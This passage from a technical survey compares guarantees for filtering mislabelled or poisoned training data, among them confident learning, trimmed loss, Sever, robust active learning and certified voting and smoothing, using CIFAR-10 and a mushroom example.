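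The guarantee is even weaker for human labelling errors. On the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, TRV's AUROC was 0.194, slightly too high to guarantee that keeping 25% of the images would give less contamination than random selection. The bound on contamination was 9.3%, compared with a corruption rate of 9.0%, although the measured contamination was 1.7%. Keeping 27% of the images would have brought the bound below the corruption rate. On the noisiest labels, the AUROC was 0.407 and the bound was 74%, although the measured contamination was 33.5%.

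### A substitute for the error mask

This bound follows from exact counting and requires no assumptions about networks, losses or adversaries. But computing the AUROC requires the *error mask*, the record of which labels are wrong, and anyone who has the mask can count the errors in the subset directly or delete them. The bound therefore gives a defender no protection by itself. It is useful for understanding why a score fails, and one AUROC gives bounds for a whole range of keep fractions.

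If someone can judge labels reliably, checking a random sample of the kept subset gives a tighter limit than the AUROC does. For example, if an annotator checks 200 randomly chosen images that TRV kept and finds 7 wrong labels, a standard binomial calculation puts the contamination below 7% with 95% confidence. Horváth and colleagues, however, assume that the defender has no trusted labels.

The label-free check described earlier replaces the error mask with a *pseudo-mask*, the set of labels to which every proxy assigns a probability below one half. In the main CIFAR-10 test, the pseudo-mask omitted about 2,500 of the 12,500 errors and included about 1,400 correctly labelled images.

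| Score | AUROC, true mask | AUROC, pseudo-mask |
|---|---|---|
| Loss under one proxy | 0.929 | 0.977 |
| Mean loss rank | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| DR-IS | 0.254 | 0.167 |

The error does not change the conclusion for the two loss scores, because both values lie above 0.8125, but it does for DR-IS. A defender with only the pseudo-mask would compute an AUROC of 0.167, below the threshold of 0.1875, and would conclude that a DR-IS subset was guaranteed to be no more contaminated than a random one. The true value of 0.254 is above the threshold, so there is no such guarantee. The DR-IS subset was cleaner than a random one, with 7% contamination, but a ranking with the same true AUROC could have produced a subset with 33% contamination.

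The estimate errs in this direction because the pseudo-mask marks an example's label only when all the proxies reject it. Such examples have DR-IS scores close to zero, since the proxies' ranks hardly differ on them. A wrong label that at least one proxy accepts goes unmarked, although such labels tend to have high DR-IS scores. The check therefore counts as clean many of the errors that DR-IS is most likely to keep.

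The same bias would lead a defender to underestimate how often a DR-IS sampler visits wrong labels. Under the pseudo-mask, the mean score of the wrong labels was 0.22 times the overall mean, while the true ratio was 0.44. Using the visit identity with the usual smoothing, the defender would expect visits at 0.29 times the uniform rate, but the real rate is 0.49 times uniform.

Horváth and colleagues state in their main text that the estimates reproduce every comparison with random selection. The DR-IS figures in their appendix contradict this, and there they conclude more cautiously that the estimates support the order of the scores but not their absolute values. The cautious conclusion is the right one, because the thresholds depend on absolute values. There is also no proven limit on an estimate's error. If the proxies have learned a consistent error, a subset full of false labels can pass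 the check.

### Separation in a large ensemble

A second theorem by Horváth and colleagues requires no mask. It gives conditions under which the DR-IS scores of nearly all wrong labels fall below those of enough right ones to fill the subset. The conditions concern the distribution of proxies that the training procedure could produce, of which the K actual proxies are independent draws:

- Wrong labels are reliably hard. Except for a fraction φ of them, each wrong label ranks in the hardest fraction τ of the data with probability at least 1 − γ.
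- Proxies disagree about enough of the correctly labelled examples. At least αN of these have a rank whose variance over all possible proxies is at least v.

If v is large enough compared with τ and γ, and the ensemble is large enough, the αN highest-scoring examples very probably include none of the reliably hard wrong labels. Only the exceptional fraction φ of wrong labels can then be kept, so the contamination is at most φε/α. This bound improves on random selection when φ is smaller than the keep fraction α. A further assumption about how much the exceptional labels vary in rank can lower the bound.

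The proof first compares expected scores and then bounds the random error. All but a share γ of the proxies, at most, rank a reliably hard wrong label within the hardest fraction τ. Those ranks lie in an interval of length τ, so their variance is at most τ²/4, and the remaining proxies add at most γ. The expected DR-IS score is therefore at most τ²/4 + γ for a reliably hard wrong label and at least v for a disputed right label, up to a factor of 1 − 1/K in both bounds.

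Replacing one proxy by another changes any DR-IS score by less than 1/K. McDiarmid's inequality limits how far a quantity strays from its expected value when no single random input has much effect on it. Applied to all N examples at once, it keeps every score within

r = √(ln(2N/p) / (2K))

of its expected value, except with probability p. The two groups separate when the gap between their expected scores is larger than 2r:

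(1 − 1/K)(v − τ²/4 − γ) > 2r.

For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 and p = 0.05, the logarithm is about 14.5, so r is about 1.55 with three proxies (K = 3). A DR-IS score is the variance of numbers between 0 and 1, so it cannot exceed 0.25. The theorem is therefore vacuous at K = 3, because the error it allows is about six times the largest possible score.

In the best possible case, τ and γ are zero and v is 0.25. Every wrong label would then be the hardest example under every proxy, and each disputed right label would be the hardest under half of the proxies and the easiest under the rest. If we drop the factor 1 − 1/K, the condition becomes K > 32 · 14.5, which requires at least 465 proxies. Training that many proxies of the usual size would take more than three times as much compute as training the final network.

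The values measured in the CIFAR-10 experiments are far from this ideal. The variance v was between 0.0085 and 0.0145, and even the highest value would require about 140,000 proxies if τ and γ were zero. But γ was about 0.2 to 0.3, because a wrongly labeled example often falls outside the hardest ranks under some proxy. This makes the gap v − τ²/4 − γ negative. Adding proxies reduces r but does not change the gap, so the theorem gives no bound for any ensemble size.

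The theorem still fails with a wider band for the hard examples. A larger τ lowers γ, since fewer proxies place a wrong label outside the band, but once τ exceeds 0.24, the term τ²/4 alone is larger than 0.0145. The corresponding theorem for TRV also fails, because it needs τ + γ below 0.25.

The theorem's bound is loose because its worst case is much worse than what happens in practice. It counts each escape as if the wrong label had moved to the far end of the ranking, which gives a ceiling of at least 0.2 for the expected score. The measured average for wrong labels was 0.006, below the overall average of 0.014. In a separate ensemble of 32 proxies, trained with 10% high-norm flips, the average gap between clean and corrupted examples grew with the number of proxies and levelled off at about eight proxies. The experiments thus show the mechanism that the theorem describes, but Horváth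 and colleagues acknowledge that the low contamination with three proxies is an empirical finding. An adversary can also violate the theorem's first condition by introducing errors that the proxies learn as a pattern.

### Guarantees with other assumptions

Confident learning aims at a stronger conclusion, the exact set of wrong labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, assume that label noise depends only on the class. Each example of class j receives the label i with a fixed probability, whatever the example looks like. The method takes predicted probabilities from a model that did not train on the examples it judges, and sets a threshold for each class:

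t_j = the average predicted probability of class j among the examples labelled j.

An example counts as belonging to class j if its predicted probability for j is at least t_j. If several classes meet this condition, the example counts as belonging to the one with the highest predicted probability. An example labelled "dog" that counts as a cat is a suspected label error.

In an example dataset of 5,000 cat pictures and 5,000 dog pictures, 70% of the cats are labelled "dog" and 10% of the dogs are labelled "cat". A model that has learned these rates exactly, and nothing else about individual pictures, gives the following probabilities.

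| | "cat" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Every cat | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Every dog | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Threshold | 0.25 | 0.81 |

The images labelled "cat" are 1,500 cats and 500 dogs, so the "cat" threshold is (1,500 · 0.30 + 500 · 0.10)/2,000 = 0.25. Every cat reaches the "cat" threshold and misses the "dog" one, and every dog does the opposite. The method therefore finds all 4,000 wrong labels, even though most of the cats are mislabelled. Small-loss selection would fail here, because the label "dog" has the smaller loss for a cat. The method avoids this failure because the real dogs have higher probabilities of "dog", which raise the "dog" threshold above the cats' probabilities.

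Northcutt and colleagues also give conditions under which the result stays exact when the predicted probabilities contain errors. In the example, the result stays exact as long as the errors leave every picture on the correct side of both thresholds. The probabilities for the cat pictures exceed their threshold by only 0.05.

Under the class-conditional assumption, an adversary can choose how often to confuse two classes, but not which images to mislabel. If the adversary labels only cats on grass as dogs, a model can learn that rule and give those images a high probability for "dog". The images then reach the "dog" threshold, and the method accepts their labels. The assumption may also be too simple for accidental errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the errors confident learning found in CIFAR-10 did not closely match those that people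 recognized.

*Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec, 2020) introduced CRUST, which selects examples by their gradients. It picks a small number of *medoids* such that every other example has a gradient close to some medoid's. It trains on the medoids, weighting each by the number of examples it represents, and selects new ones as the network changes. The idea is that the gradients of correctly labelled examples cluster together, while wrong labels scatter the gradients in many directions, so few mislabelled examples become medoids.

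The theorem assumes that the selected subset is nearly clean and does not prove it, though the abstract could suggest such a proof when it describes selecting clean data points with strong theoretical guarantees. The theorem applies to a network with a single output, trained with squared loss, where each class corresponds to a number between −1 and 1. If the closest two of these numbers are a distance m apart, the fraction of wrong labels among the medoids must be below m/8. The medoids must also represent the network's derivatives accurately enough. Under these assumptions, gradient descent on the subset does not overfit the wrong labels in it.

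The assumption becomes stricter as the number of classes grows. With C classes, m is at most 2/(C − 1), so the permitted contamination is at most 25% for two classes, 2.8% for ten and 0.25% for a hundred. TRV's subset in the main CIFAR-10 test was 3.6% contaminated, so it would not satisfy the assumption.

Mirzasoleiman and colleagues support the assumption with experiments on randomly flipped labels, in which CRUST found almost all the clean examples. Random flips suit the method because a mislabelled cat's gradient with respect to the logits depends on its false label, so flips to nine different classes send the gradients in nine directions. If an adversary labels many cats "dog", their gradients point roughly the same way and form a tight cluster far from the real dogs. A method designed to select a representative near every example would tend to pick one from that cluster.

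*A Topological Filter for Learning with Label Noise* (2020) also uses clustering, but on the features that a network extracts from the inputs. Among the examples with a given label, it connects near neighbours and keeps the largest connected group. This is guaranteed to collect clean data with high probability, but the guarantee requires the correctly labelled examples of a class to form the largest group. An adversary who relabels enough cats as dogs could make cats the largest group under the label "dog", and the filter would then keep them and discard the real dogs.

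*Knockoffs-SPR* (2023) gives the guarantee closest to what a defender would want. The user sets an upper limit on the *false selection rate*, the expected share of wrong labels among the selected examples, and the method chooses a subset that stays within that limit. The method fits a linear model in which each example has its own extra term, a *mean shift*. If the model fits the label without the shift, the shift is zero and the label counts as clean. In statistics, knockoffs are artificial controls that a procedure should not select, so the number it selects indicates how many false selections it is making.

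This guarantee limits contamination directly and requires no error mask. It uses the linear model as the standard of correctness instead, so it is only as good as the model's ability to distinguish false labels from correct ones. If an adversary's false labels follow a pattern that the linear model fits well, their shifts will be close to zero, like those of correct labels.

### Selecting a subset by its loss on trusted data

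A theorem from October 2026 instead assumes a small set of trusted examples. *Metagradient* methods train a model, then use the derivative of its loss on the trusted examples with respect to each training example's weight to determine which examples to weight more or less. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) develops such a method for reward models and proves results for a simplified version that considers every possible subset.

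The filtering theorem concerns linear regression. Each of the n training examples has two informative features and many weak, irrelevant ones, all Gaussian. There are more features than training and trusted examples combined. A label has an error of size δ whenever a certain irrelevant feature is positive, so each label is wrong with probability one half. For every subset of k = αn training examples, the procedure finds the linear model with the smallest coefficients that fits the subset exactly. It then selects the subset whose model has the lowest loss on the trusted examples.

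For a keep fraction below one half, the probability that the selected subset is *entirely* clean tends, as δ grows without limit, to the probability that at least k clean examples exist. That probability is at least

1 − exp(−2(1/2 − α)² n).

With n = 100 and α = 0.25, the chance of failure is below four in a million. The paper's main text gives a weaker version of the bound, without the factor of 2. A single trusted example is enough.

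The proof is short. A fitted linear model depends linearly on its labels, so for a subset S its coefficients are

β(0) + δu,

where β(0) is the fit without errors and u is the effect of errors of size one. If S contains any wrong label, u is not zero, and the loss on the trusted examples eventually grows in proportion to δ². If S is clean, the loss does not depend on δ. There are finitely many subsets, so once δ is large enough, every clean subset has a lower loss than every contaminated one. The argument hardly uses the particular pattern of errors, and it should carry over to other fixed patterns that grow in size together.

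The theorem relies on errors that can grow without limit, which is the main obstacle to applying it to labels. Suppose the best clean subset has a loss of 0.5, and a subset with one wrong label has a loss of about 0.1 + 0.001δ², where δ is the size of the label's error. The procedure selects the contaminated subset until δ reaches 20. In classification, changing "cat" to "dog" moves the one-hot label by √2, which is the largest change an adversary can make. Because δ cannot grow beyond that, the theorem does not show that the same search would reject every flipped label.

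The search is also impossible in practice, because with 100 examples and k = 25 there are about 2.4 × 10²³ subsets. Driss and colleagues' metagradient method adjusts continuous weights step by step and keeps all the data, and they do not claim that it finds the best subset.

They tested that method on preference labels from Arena, a platform where people compare the answers of language models. They mixed 10,000 comparisons the platform had flagged as coming from bots or adversaries with 10,000 to 100,000 human ones, and used 3,000 expert comparisons as trusted data. During training, the weights of the bot data shifted downwards, and in almost all mixtures the reward model recovered the performance it had lost. In the mixtures with 60,000 and 100,000 human comparisons, the weights noticeably overfitted the trusted set. The flagged comparisons were real, but nobody had designed them to evade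 this method.

The table compares the guarantees by what they require.

| Guarantee | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC bound | The true error mask is available | Contamination lies in an exact range |
| Separation theorem | Nearly every proxy finds wrong labels hard; hundreds of proxies at least | Only exceptional wrong labels enter the subset |
| Confident learning | Errors depend only on the class; good enough probabilities | The method finds every wrong label |
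| CRUST | The subset is already nearly clean | Training does not overfit its wrong labels |
| Topological filter | Right labels form the largest group in each class | The subset is clean with high probability |
| *Knockoffs-SPR* | A linear model accounts for the right labels | Expected contamination stays below a chosen limit |
| Selection by target loss | Trusted examples; linear regression; unlimited errors; exhaustive search | The subset is entirely clean |

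A defender without trusted labels has to make assumptions of this kind. The two mushroom worlds produce the same data, but every photograph of the contested species is mislabeled in one world or the other. A rule that guarantees at most 5% contamination in both worlds can therefore fill at most 10% of its subset with that species, which is half the species' natural share. To keep more, the defender would have to assume in advance that one of the worlds is not the real one.

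## Guarantees on the trained model instead of the subset

A bound on contamination limits how many kept labels are wrong, but a model's error also depends on where the wrong labels are and which correct ones remain. Suppose a classifier labels photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous. There are 20 equally common species, and the classifier gives every photograph of a species the most common label among that species' training photographs. The table compares three training sets of 1,000 photographs each.

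| Training set | Contamination | Error on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 photographs per species, 100 random wrong labels | 10% | 0% |
| 50 photographs per species, 26 wrong labels, all on one species | 2.6% | 5% |
| No wrong labels, but a filter has removed four species | 0% | 10% |

Of the three sets, the one with the fewest wrong labels produces the least accurate model. In the first set, each species has about 5 wrong labels out of 50, so the majority label is correct for every species. In the second, one species has 26 wrong labels out of 50, enough to reverse its majority label. In the third, the classifier has to guess on a fifth of its inputs and gets half of those wrong.

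Real classifiers can be even more sensitive to a few well-chosen labels. In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) attacked a classifier trained on 1,800 labeled pictures of dogs and fish. For more than 99% of the test pictures, they could change the prediction by flipping at most 23 training labels, or 1.3% of the total. They chose the flips separately for each picture, so the result does not show that one set of 23 flips would change most of the predictions.

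### Iterative trimmed loss minimization

One way to get a guarantee about the model is to choose the subset and the model together. The *trimmed loss* of a model is its total loss on the αN examples it fits best, where α is the keep fraction. Finding the model with the smallest trimmed loss is intractable in general, even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, approximate it by repeating small-loss selection:

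1. Train a model on all the data.
2. Keep the αN examples with the smallest loss under the current model.
3. Retrain on those examples, and return to step 2.

If retraining finds the best fit each time, neither step can raise the trimmed loss, but the procedure may still settle on a model that is not the best overall.

Their main theorem covers linear regression where an adversary may replace the outputs of some examples but not the inputs. The fraction of examples kept must be below the share of clean examples, and that share must exceed a constant that depends on the features. Under these conditions, the distance between the fitted coefficients and the true ones at least halves in each round, until it reaches a level set by the ordinary noise in the clean outputs. Without such noise, ten rounds reduce the distance by a factor of more than 1,000.

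A counting argument explains why the wrong outputs do so little harm. Since α is below the clean share, every corrupted example in the subset leaves at least one clean example outside it, with a loss at least as large. If the current model is nearly right, clean examples have small losses, so any corrupted example selected must also lie close to the model's prediction and can't move the model far.

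The guarantee has a limit even with unlimited data. In simulations with large output noise, the error stopped falling as the sample grew. Selection favours clean examples whose noise happens to agree with the current model, and more data does not remove that bias.

The theorem also assumes that every subset of the permitted size still determines all the coefficients well, which rules out the damage in the third mushroom set. If each species has its own coefficient, a subset of 900 photographs can omit a whole species and leave that species' coefficient undetermined, so the theorem would not apply.

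Shen and Sanghavi tested the method on deep networks, for which they have no such theorem. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy. In the rows with systematic errors, every mislabeled example from a given class has the same wrong label.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Iterative trimming | Clean examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, systematic | 80.2% | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| 40%, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |
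| 50%, random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70%, random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |

The gain of 19 points with 40% systematic errors is much larger than the 2.4 points that AUM cleaning gained against a similar pattern. But the networks differed, and Shen and Sanghavi set the keep fraction five points below the true clean share, whereas AUM cleaning had to estimate its cutoff. When data are scarce, filtering with a poor estimate of the clean share can be worse than not filtering. On a twentieth of MNIST with 70% random errors, a keep fraction 15 points below the clean share gave 68.0% accuracy, compared with 80.9% without filtering.

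### Sever: looking for a shared direction

A loss filter considers each example alone, but an adversary who wants to move a model needs many examples to pull it the same way. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, look for that common pull:

1. Train a model on the current data until the mean gradient is close to zero.
2. Compute each example's gradient and subtract the mean.
3. Find the direction v in which these centred gradients vary most.
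4. Score each example by the square of its centred gradient's component along v.
5. If the scores sum to less than a threshold, stop. Otherwise draw a random cutoff between zero and the largest score, remove every example at or above it, and return to step 1.

The random cutoff removes each example with a probability proportional to its score. If the corrupted examples account for most of the total score, the cutoff removes more corrupted examples than clean ones in expectation.

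Corrupted gradients can stand out along one direction even when their norms don't distinguish them from clean ones. Suppose a model has 500 weights, and the clean gradients have independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1. A tenth of the examples are corrupted, and their gradients have the same distribution but shifted by 5 along one direction. This shifts the overall mean by 0.5, so after centring, the corrupted gradients average 4.5 along that direction and the clean ones average −0.5.

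| | Clean example | Corrupted example |
|---|---|---|
| Typical norm of the centred gradient | 22.4 | 22.8 |
| Average score along the shared direction | 1.25 | 21.25 |

A difference of 0.4 in gradient norm is too small to filter on, because the norms of clean gradients have a standard deviation of about 0.7. But the scores differ by a factor of 17. The procedure can also find the direction without being given it, because the variance along it is 3.25, while chance alone would raise the largest variance to only about 1.7 with 5,000 examples.

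The same reasoning gives the error bound. Let g be the mean gradient of the clean examples at the fitted weights. The overall mean is zero, so the mean gradient of the corrupted examples must be −g(1 − ε)/ε. With ε = 0.1, it is nine times as long as g and points the opposite way. The difference between the two groups alone produces a variance of

(1 − ε)‖g‖² + ε · ((1 − ε)/ε)²‖g‖² = ((1 − ε)/ε)‖g‖²

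along g. If no direction has a variance above V, then

‖g‖ ≤ √(Vε/(1 − ε)).

So once the variance is small in every direction, the clean examples by themselves would hardly move the model, whatever corrupted examples remain.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a bound under strong contamination, where the adversary sees the sample and replaces any εN examples. They assume that the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction at all weights, and that their mean is within σ√ε of the true gradient. With probability at least 9/10, the method returns weights where the gradient of the true loss has norm at most of order σ√ε, plus the optimizer's tolerance. The bound does not grow with the number of weights.

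A small gradient means that the loss is close to its minimum if the loss is convex, but a deep network can have a small gradient and still classify poorly. The guaranteed excess loss also shrinks slowly as the corruption rate ε falls. For two standard losses for linear classifiers, it is of order ε^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. At a corruption rate of 1%, ε^(1/4) is about 0.32, before any constants.

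The experiments used only linear models, and the attacks added examples with invented inputs. On the Enron spam data with 1% added outliers, the worst test error across 96 attack settings was 7.3%, compared with 3% with no outliers and 13.4–20.5% for other filters, including removal by loss and by gradient norm. On some attacked regression data, most of these other filters did worse than no filter because they removed mainly clean examples, which gave the remaining outliers more influence.

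With 3% outliers, Sever's error on the spam data reached 13.5% after two rounds of removal. Some outliers initially had zero gradients because the model classified them correctly, so Sever could detect them only after removing the others. A third round reduced the error on the six difficult attacks to at most 7.4%.

Sever should often work well against label flips, because relabelling many cats as dogs shifts their logit gradients in the same direction. However, the gradients of a rare group of correctly labelled pictures may also share a distinct direction, and Sever could remove that group. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often have a few directions of large variance, for which the theorem's bound is weak.

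### Active learning and the region of disagreement

Trimming and Sever start with all the labels, whereas an active learner requests them one at a time from a stream of inputs. An early mistake can therefore affect which labels it receives later.

Disagreement-based methods keep a *version space*, the set of classifiers in some class that still fit the labels well enough. The *region of disagreement* is the set of inputs on which at least two of these classifiers differ. Suppose each classifier is a threshold between 0 and 1, and those in the version space lie between 0.48 and 0.54. They disagree only on inputs in that interval, so the learner requests labels for about 6% of inputs if the inputs are evenly spread. It requests labels less often as the interval shrinks.

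Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, replace the yes-or-no decision with a probability. For each new input x, the learner computes

p = max [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(g(x), y)],

where ℓ is a loss between 0 and 1, and the maximum runs over all surviving classifiers f and g and all possible labels y. It requests the label with probability p and gives it a weight of 1/p. If the largest gap in loss is 0.25, the learner requests a quarter of such labels and counts each one four times, which keeps its estimate of the loss unbiased, as in importance sampling.

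After t inputs, the learner drops every classifier whose weighted loss exceeds the smallest one by more than

Δₜ = √((8/t) · ln(2t(t + 1)H²/δ)),

where H is the number of classifiers in the class. With probability at least 1 − δ, the best classifier is never dropped, and the learner's final choice is within 2Δ of it. For 1,000 classifiers and δ = 0.05, 2Δ is 0.34 after 10,000 inputs and 0.04 after a million.

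This guarantee assumes that all examples come from one fixed distribution. If that distribution contains wrong labels, the learner converges to the classifier that best fits all the labels, including the wrong ones. If the corruption changes over time, the learner may permanently discard the best classifier.

In *Corruption Robust Active Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2021) study two-class problems in which the corruption changes over time. Their adversary is oblivious, meaning it decides in advance how much to distort the label probabilities at each step. The total corruption C is the sum over all steps of the largest change in any input's label probability. A learner that requests every label recovers once the number of inputs n is large compared with C, because correct labels eventually outweigh the wrong ones.

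A standard method called RobustCAL can fail, as they show with three kinds of input. The numbers here are one instance of their construction.

| Kind of input | Share | Probability of label 1 | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.64 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.35 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Classifier A has an error of 0.32 and classifier B has an error of 0.33. The adversary lowers the probability of label 1 on the first kind of input from 1/2 to 15/32, which raises A's apparent error to 0.34 and reduces B's to 0.31. After enough examples, RobustCAL drops A. With only B left, there is no disagreement, so the learner never requests another label, even if the corruption stops. A learner that requests every label would prefer A again by the time it had seen about four times as many inputs as the adversary corrupted.

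Chen and colleagues first repair the method by making it drop classifiers less readily. They widen the allowed gap between two classifiers by half the share of inputs on which the two disagree. Here that adds 0.325, far more than the apparent gap of 0.03, so the method keeps A. If at every check the corruption so far is at most an eighth of the number of inputs, the modified method is essentially as accurate as learning from all the labels and requests about as many labels as it would without corruption.

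An adversary who corrupts nearly everything at the start and then stops violates this condition while keeping C small. CALruption is designed for that case and never drops a classifier permanently. It keeps requesting labels for examples on which poor-looking classifiers differ, but less often, and it estimates the gaps with a method that resists extreme weights.

The excess error is then at most the target accuracy plus a term of order C/n, however the adversary spreads the corruption over time. The method needs roughly C extra labels, and it also needs more unlabelled inputs. For a target of 0.01 and a best possible error of 0.05, it needs on the order of 10,000 inputs instead of 600, ignoring constants and logarithms.

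The bound contains the term 24C/n, so 1% corruption concentrated in a few periods can add as much as 0.24 to the guaranteed error. If the same corruption is spread thinly and the best classifier has an error of 0.05, the added term is 0.012. Neither algorithm is computationally efficient, and Chen and colleagues leave adversaries who react to the learner for future work. Still, RobustCAL's failure suggests that pruning methods may also fail if they score the data once without later rechecking the examples they dropped.

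### Certified votes

A *pointwise certificate* gives a number of label changes that could not have altered a particular prediction. It does not require knowing which labels are wrong. A bound on average error, by contrast, does not identify which predictions an adversary has changed.

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain such certificates by voting. Their version for label flips works as follows:

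1. Sort the training inputs by their pixel values, ignoring the labels, and deal them out into k groups.
2. Learn features from all the inputs without using any labels.
3. Train one classifier per group on those features, using only that group's labels.
4. Let the k classifiers vote on each new input.

Each label belongs to exactly one group, so flipping a label can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture, with 160 votes for "cat", 60 for "dog" and 30 for other classes. Each flip can move at most one vote from "cat" to "dog", which reduces the lead by two. After 50 flips the count could be 110 to 110, and ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed list. The prediction is therefore certified against (160 − 60)/2 = 50 flips if "cat" comes before "dog" in the list, and 49 otherwise.

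The certificate also applies when the voting models were trained on data that was already corrupted. If at most 50 labels are wrong, training on the correct labels would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be incorrect, because the certificate covers only the effect of the flipped labels.

Levine and Feizi also have a more general version that tolerates added and removed examples. A label flip counts as one removal and one addition, so the same vote would certify only 25 flips. Each classifier trains on only the inputs in its own group, which lowers its accuracy. The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10. The median certificate is the largest number of changes at which at least half of the test images are correctly classified and certified.

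| Version | Groups | Accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 50 | 70.2% | 9 additions or removals |
| Label flips | 50 | 90.9% | 25 flips |
| Label flips | 250 | 90.3% | 124 flips |
| Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 flips |

The strongest median certificate covers changes to 0.8% of the 50,000 labels. FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, changed 2% of them, and the main comparisons of filters used data with 25% changed. A certificate can't cover more flips than half the number of groups, so protection against 12,500 flips would need at least 25,000 groups, with an average of no more than two labels each.

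Certificates can be much stronger on easy problems. A specialized version for telling the digits 1 and 7 apart had 95.5% accuracy and certified every correct prediction against 5,952 flipped labels out of 13,007. The two digits probably look so different that learning to separate them takes very few labels.

In the mushroom worlds, if the photographs of a species are split evenly between the two labels, the votes on it will be nearly even and the certificate close to zero, correctly indicating that the labels do not settle the answer. If the adversary has relabelled all 1,000 photographs of a species, the vote may be 250 to 0 for the wrong answer. The certificate is still valid, but it covers only 125 flips, and the adversary made 1,000.

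*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the certificates by using each example to train several classifiers in a structured way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided that the trigger does not work on a model trained on clean data. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is optimal up to a constant factor, so there may be little room for improvement in general.

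### Randomized smoothing over labels

Rosenfeld and colleagues had earlier derived certificates by adding noise to the labels. If each training label is flipped independently with probability q and a classifier is trained on the result, its prediction for a given input can depend on which labels were flipped. The smoothed prediction is the most probable one. A few adversarial flips cannot change it if it is clearly more probable than the alternatives and the flips hardly change the distribution of noisy data sets.

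For two classes, one adversarial flip moves the distribution by (1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q), measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and r flips move it r times as far. The majority cannot change as long as this distance is at most −½ ln(4p(1 − p)), where p is the winner's share of the predictions. Solving for r gives

r ≤ −ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) ln((1 − q)/q)).

| Winner's share p | Certified flips, q = 0.1 | Certified flips, q = 0.4 |
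|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 19 |
| 0.9999 | 2 | 48 |

More noise certifies more flips for the same p but makes the predictions less consistent, which lowers p. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe a tighter calculation that certifies about twice as many flips.

"Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing" uses a linear classifier on features learned without the training labels, because training thousands of networks on noisy labels would take far too much computation. With least squares, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so a formula can bound p, the probability that a classifier trained on randomly flipped labels predicts a given class. Because the bound doesn't rely on sampling, the certificate holds with certainty rather than only with high probability.

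On the dog and fish pictures, the smoothed classifier's predictions were both correct and certified against 23 label flips for 81.3% of the test set. The same number of flips was enough to change almost every prediction of the undefended classifier. On CIFAR-10, predictions were correct and certified against up to 175 flips for half the test images, less than half the number of flips Levine and Feizi later achieved.

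### What a small trusted data set buys

A few trusted labels can give a guarantee about the model without any assumption about how the adversary corrupted the training labels. Suppose someone trains ten models with different filters and tests them on 1,000 randomly drawn, correctly labelled examples that played no part in training. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 95% confidence, all ten true error rates are within 5.5 percentage points of the measured ones. With 5,000 examples the margin is 2.5 points. The guarantee covers only inputs like the trusted ones, so a backdoor could still go unnoticed.

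Trusted data can also guide training. MentorNet has versions with and without trusted examples, and Shen and Sanghavi compare its published results on CIFAR-10 with random label errors.

| Method | Trusted examples | 40% wrong | 80% wrong | No wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MentorNet | 0 | 77.6% | 28.3% | 96% |
| MentorNet | 5,000 | 88.7% | 46.3% | 96% |
| Iterative trimming | 0 | 86.1% | 42.2% | 92.4% |

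Using 5,000 trusted examples improved MentorNet's results by 11 points at the lower corruption rate and 18 at the higher one. Iterative trimming came within a few points of those improved results without any trusted examples, although its network was weaker on clean labels. It did use a rough estimate of the corruption rate. So when label errors are random, a good selection rule can replace much of the trusted data.

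That should not hold for errors that follow a pattern, because trusted labels may be the only evidence against them. The number of trusted labels needed depends on the size of the group the adversary targets. A random trusted sample needs about 300 examples to have a 95% chance of including a species that makes up 1% of the inputs, and about 3,000 for a species that makes up 0.1%. Choosing examples by species takes far fewer labels, if someone can recognize the species without knowing whether it is edible. In the opening example, three trusted labels for each of the 20 species would total 60 and would expose the species on which the majority label is wrong.
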